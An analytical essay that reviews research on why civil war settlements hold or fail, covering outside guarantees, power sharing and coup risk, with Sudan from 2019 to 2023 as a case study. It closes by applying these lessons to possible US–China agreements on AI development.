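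Walter adds that factions may refuse a plan that is 95 percent safe, which is hard to explain by average payoffs alone. With Gan's payoffs, such a plan would be worth 0.95 × 2.5 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 2.4, against 1.0 for continued conflict. At that level of risk, a side would refuse only if it valued being betrayed at less than −27.5 instead of 0.6. Factions that refuse must either dread annihilation that much or think the danger is well above 5 percent.

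An outside power can protect both sides while they disarm. Walter's definition of such a guarantee includes anything from a leader's public promise of intervention to a force of 10,000 troops or more.

| | Settled | Fought until one side won |
|---|---|---|
| Talks with an outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| Talks without one | 2 | 9 |
| No talks | 0 | 24 |

The two settlements without a guarantee were in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. In both wars the parties relied on fighters whose loyalty they had to buy or negotiate, so they had no organised armies to give up.

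Outside powers might offer guarantees only where peace is already likely. Walter checked for this by reading the history of the talks. In Uganda in 1985, the parties agreed to share the government and form a new army, but Britain and Canada declined to join a peacekeeping force, and nobody carried out the terms.

The evidence is less clear-cut than the table suggests. In Chad in 1979, three African states promised a force that did not arrive on time, and the agreement collapsed. Counting that promise as a guarantee would make the record six successes out of seven. Walter also counts Lebanon's 1976 agreement as a success, although historians usually date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* asks whether forceful guarantees are necessary. El Salvador's war ended in 1992 under a United Nations mission of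 observers and police, with no combat troops.

A weak guarantee may be enough if the settlement leaves each side some strength of its own. In 1972, southern Sudanese rebels made peace with little more guarantee than the Ethiopian emperor's personal promise of their safety. But the settlement also gave them a regional government and called for half the soldiers in the army's southern command to be southerners. The peace lasted until 1983, when southern troops mutinied as the government was dismantling the region's autonomy.

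### Whether more power sharing brings longer peace

Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, examined the terms of settlements instead of the guarantees behind them. They studied 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998 and counted how many of four kinds of power sharing each agreement contained:

- **Political:** each group gets a share of seats or offices, as in Bosnia's three-person presidency.
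- **Military:** rebels join the national army, or each side keeps its own forces.
- **Territorial:** a group governs its own region.
- **Economic:** the government redistributes income or shares control of natural resources.

Hartzell and Hoddie found that agreements with more kinds of power sharing were more likely to last. They used survival analysis, which estimates how the risk of a breakdown depends on an agreement's features and includes cases where peace still holds. *Why Peace endures* (Caplan 2017) compares the method to medical research on how long patients survive.

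Some studies count the power sharing that agreements promise, but the parties do not always carry it out. *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (Hoddie and Hartzell, 2003) examined 16 agreements that included military power sharing. The parties carried it out in full in only half the cases, and peace was more likely to hold in those cases. *Managing Conflict after Civil War* (Hoddie, 2014) suggests that having several kinds of power sharing protects a group if one of them fails. It treats Rwanda, where an agreement with extensive power sharing preceded the 1994 genocide, as an exception.

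Later work estimates the size of the effect and suggests that the type of power sharing matters more than how many types a settlement includes. Johnson (2020), in *Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection*, studied 168 pairs of governments and rebel groups that signed settlements between 1975 and 2015. A conflict counted as over if the rebels stopped fighting within six months and stayed inactive for at least five years. This happened in 72 pairs. The table gives her estimates for an otherwise average conflict.

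| Political power sharing in the settlement | Predicted chance that the conflict ends |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| A coalition that lasts only until elections | 22% |
| Lasting guarantees in the constitution | 94% |

Johnson attributes the difference to the unequal positions of the two sides. The government never fully disarms, and it usually has the advantage in elections. Rebels who expect to lose therefore have a reason to defect while they still have weapons. In Angola in 1992, Jonas Savimbi took his UNITA rebels back to war after the first round of an election went against him. In Burundi, by contrast, a settlement in 2003 gave the Tutsi minority an effective veto in parliament no matter who won elections.

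She found a similar pattern in the army. Settlements that gave rebel leaders places in the high command or the defence ministry were more likely to end the conflict, but merging the two sides' ordinary soldiers made no measurable difference. A rebel leader who gives up his troops without gaining a command loses his main means of enforcing the deal.

The gap between 22 and 94 percent probably overstates what the clauses achieve. For example, Johnson counts Angola's 2002 agreement as a success for constitutional power sharing, but UNITA was close to defeat when it signed, weeks after the army killed Savimbi.

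Governments choose when to share power, so the selection problem that affects the record of arms treaties arises here too. In *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*, Wucherpfennig shows that this problem can make power sharing look either more or less effective than it is. After accounting for the government's choice in his estimates, he still found that sharing executive power reduces conflict.

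Pospieszna and Schneider (2013), however, found in *The Illusion of “Peace through Power-sharing”* that power sharing does not prevent wars from recurring. *The Duration of Civil War Peace Agreements* (2009) argues that agreements end sooner when the government has to give up more. Researchers also disagree about which cases to count. Sambanis (2020) reports in *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building* that one study found nine cases of power sharing after civil wars since 1945, while another found 53. When he reran a prominent analysis with a different list of conflicts, the estimated effects changed greatly. The studies support a link between power sharing and peace but do not reliably show how much peace it produces.

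### How a share of power can make a coup possible

A share of power is worth little if the ruler can easily take it back. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) therefore counts an arrangement as power sharing only if it makes the promise hard for the ruler to break. Strong courts or parliaments can do this. Where they are weak, the ruler's partner needs some military power of its own, such as control of the defence ministry or former rebel units.

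The partner can also use that force to attack. The Kurdish militia in northern Iraq made it riskier for the Iraqi government to break its promises of autonomy. After the wars of 1991 and 2003 weakened the government, the militia also helped the Kurds break away in practice.

Roessler (2011) uses this problem in *The Enemy Within* to explain why African rulers exclude rival ethnic groups even though this risks civil war. Rivals inside the government have fewer grievances than excluded rivals, but they can already reach the capital, the treasury and the state's weapons, whereas excluded rivals first have to build an army. Each partner in a government may also strike because it fears the other will. Roessler argues that rulers often prefer the risk of a distant rebellion to that of a coup, which is more likely to remove them.

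In a simplified version of Wucherpfennig's model, a ruler can exclude a rival or offer it 40 percent of the power. Full power is worth 1, and each side loses 0.2 if they fight. Because the rival doubts the ruler's promise, it values the offer at 0.32. In Wucherpfennig's model, the rival is as likely to win a fight from inside the government as from outside. The last two rows add Roessler's point that holding office improves the rival's chance of winning.

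| Ruler's choice | Rival's chance in a fight | Fighting is worth | Not fighting is worth | Rival's response | Ruler's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the rival | 50% | 0.30 | 0 | Fights | 0.30 |
| Share, and office gives the rival no advantage | 50% | 0.30 | 0.32 | Accepts | 0.68 |
| Share, and office gives it an advantage | 55% | 0.35 | 0.32 | Fights | 0.25 |
| The same, but the rival fully trusts the promise | 55% | 0.35 | 0.40 | Accepts | 0.60 |

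An advantage of only five percentage points makes the ruler prefer civil war (0.30) to sharing power (0.25), but a believable promise restores the deal.

Meng and colleagues set out three conditions that must hold together for a ruler to share power:

- The rival can credibly threaten to punish exclusion, by revolting or by withdrawing people or wealth that the ruler needs.
- Once included, the rival would rather keep its share than attack.
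- The ruler would rather accept the limits and the smaller share than exclude the rival.

A ruler may refuse to share power even when sharing would guarantee survival, because a few years of full power can be worth more than many years of partial power.

Whether sharing power invites coups depends largely on how credible a ruler can make promises. Roessler assumes that African rulers mostly cannot make credible promises, while Meng's research finds that some institutions let them. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that promises are credible in regimes founded by rebels, because the commanders have long depended on each other. South Sudan is an exception. Former rebels had governed it since independence in 2011, but war broke out in 2013 between supporters of the president and those of the vice-president he had dismissed.

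### Sudan from 2019 to 2023

In April 2019, after months of protests, Sudan's generals removed Omar al-Bashir, who had ruled since 1989. In August, the military and a civilian coalition agreed to share power for 39 months and then hold elections. A Sovereign Council of five officers and six civilians would act as head of state. An officer would chair it for the first 21 months and a civilian for the remaining 18.

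Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the army's commander, became chairman. His deputy was Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, who led the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that grew out of militias that had fought for Bashir in Darfur. The RSF had its own commanders and sources of money.

The agreement gave the civilians offices but no troops. Meng and colleagues cite it as an example of weak institutions, because nothing constrained the military enough to make its promise believable.

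On 25 October 2021, Burhan dissolved the council and the cabinet, and soldiers detained the prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok. The RSF supported the takeover. Donors froze aid and protests continued for months, but the civilians could not restore the agreement.

The military clearly moved first against the civilians, but its motive is disputed. Burhan said he acted to prevent a civil war. The civilians expected to take the chair soon, although the two sides disagreed about the date. The civilians also wanted control of the army's businesses and an investigation into the killing of protesters in 2019. The military seems to have defected before a scheduled loss of power, but the handover was not the only pressure, since the civilian coalition had split and other officers had attempted a coup in September.

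The coup left the army and the RSF as partners in power. In December 2022 they signed a framework agreement with civilian groups that promised a civilian government and a single army. The agreement required the RSF to merge into the army but left the timetable for later. The army wanted the merger to take about two years, and the RSF wanted ten. They also disagreed about who would command the RSF in the meantime. In early April 2023 they missed two dates for signing a final agreement.

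Both sides had been moving forces. Days before the war, the RSF sent troops to Merowe, near an air base in the north. On 13 April the army publicly condemned the RSF's deployments as unauthorised, and fighting began in Khartoum on 15 April.

Who fired first remains disputed. The RSF said that the army had surrounded and attacked one of its camps in the south of the city, while the army said that the RSF had attacked first. RSF fighters quickly reached the airport and the presidential palace, which suggests that they had prepared, but they would also have prepared if they had expected the army to attack.

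The motives do not settle the question either, because both sides had a reason to fight. The RSF had reason to act before a quick merger cost Hemedti his independent force, while a slow merger would have left the army with an armed rival for a decade. No outside force was ready to protect either side during the merger, because the United Nations had only a political mission in the country.

Whichever side struck first did not win quickly. The army regained Khartoum only in March 2025, and seven months later the RSF captured El Fasher, the army's last major base in Darfur.

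### What carries over to states sharing a technology

Merging armies most resembles replacing national AI programmes with a single international project. A state that closed its own programme would have less to fall back on if the project failed. Its staff inside the project would also learn methods they could take home, which could help it break out. But leaving states out would give them a reason to race. Inspected restraint avoids much of the danger Walter describes, because each side keeps its own programme and can restart it.

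Johnson's results suggest that temporary agreements such as Plan A's pause are risky, because a side that expects to be weaker when the pause ends may leave early, as rebels do before an election they expect to lose. Lasting voting rights or vetoes might reassure that side, provided it could still enforce them.

Some evidence also supports 1a3orn's argument that such a plan needs a procedure for disputes. *The dataset of Political Agreements in Internal Conflicts (PAIC)* (Fontana, Kartsonaki and colleagues, 2020) repeated Hartzell and Hoddie's later analysis with new data and found that commissions, which earlier studies had overlooked, mattered in the long term. Commissions can give former enemies a place to settle disagreements about carrying out a deal.

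Outside guarantees of civil war settlements are a poor model for an agreement between the United States and China. The guarantors Walter describes needed enough force to punish whichever side broke the settlement. Britain had enough in Zimbabwe, but no third power could protect the United States and China from each other. The two states also need a guarantee less, because they would keep their armies and nuclear weapons. They would lose that protection if the technology could defeat those weapons.

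Success rates from civil wars also cannot predict how often a technology agreement would last. Johnson counts five years without fighting as success, but a technology agreement might have to hold for much longer. And when a settlement fails, the betrayed faction can often return to war with some chance of winning, whereas a side betrayed by a decisive technological breakout might have no such chance.
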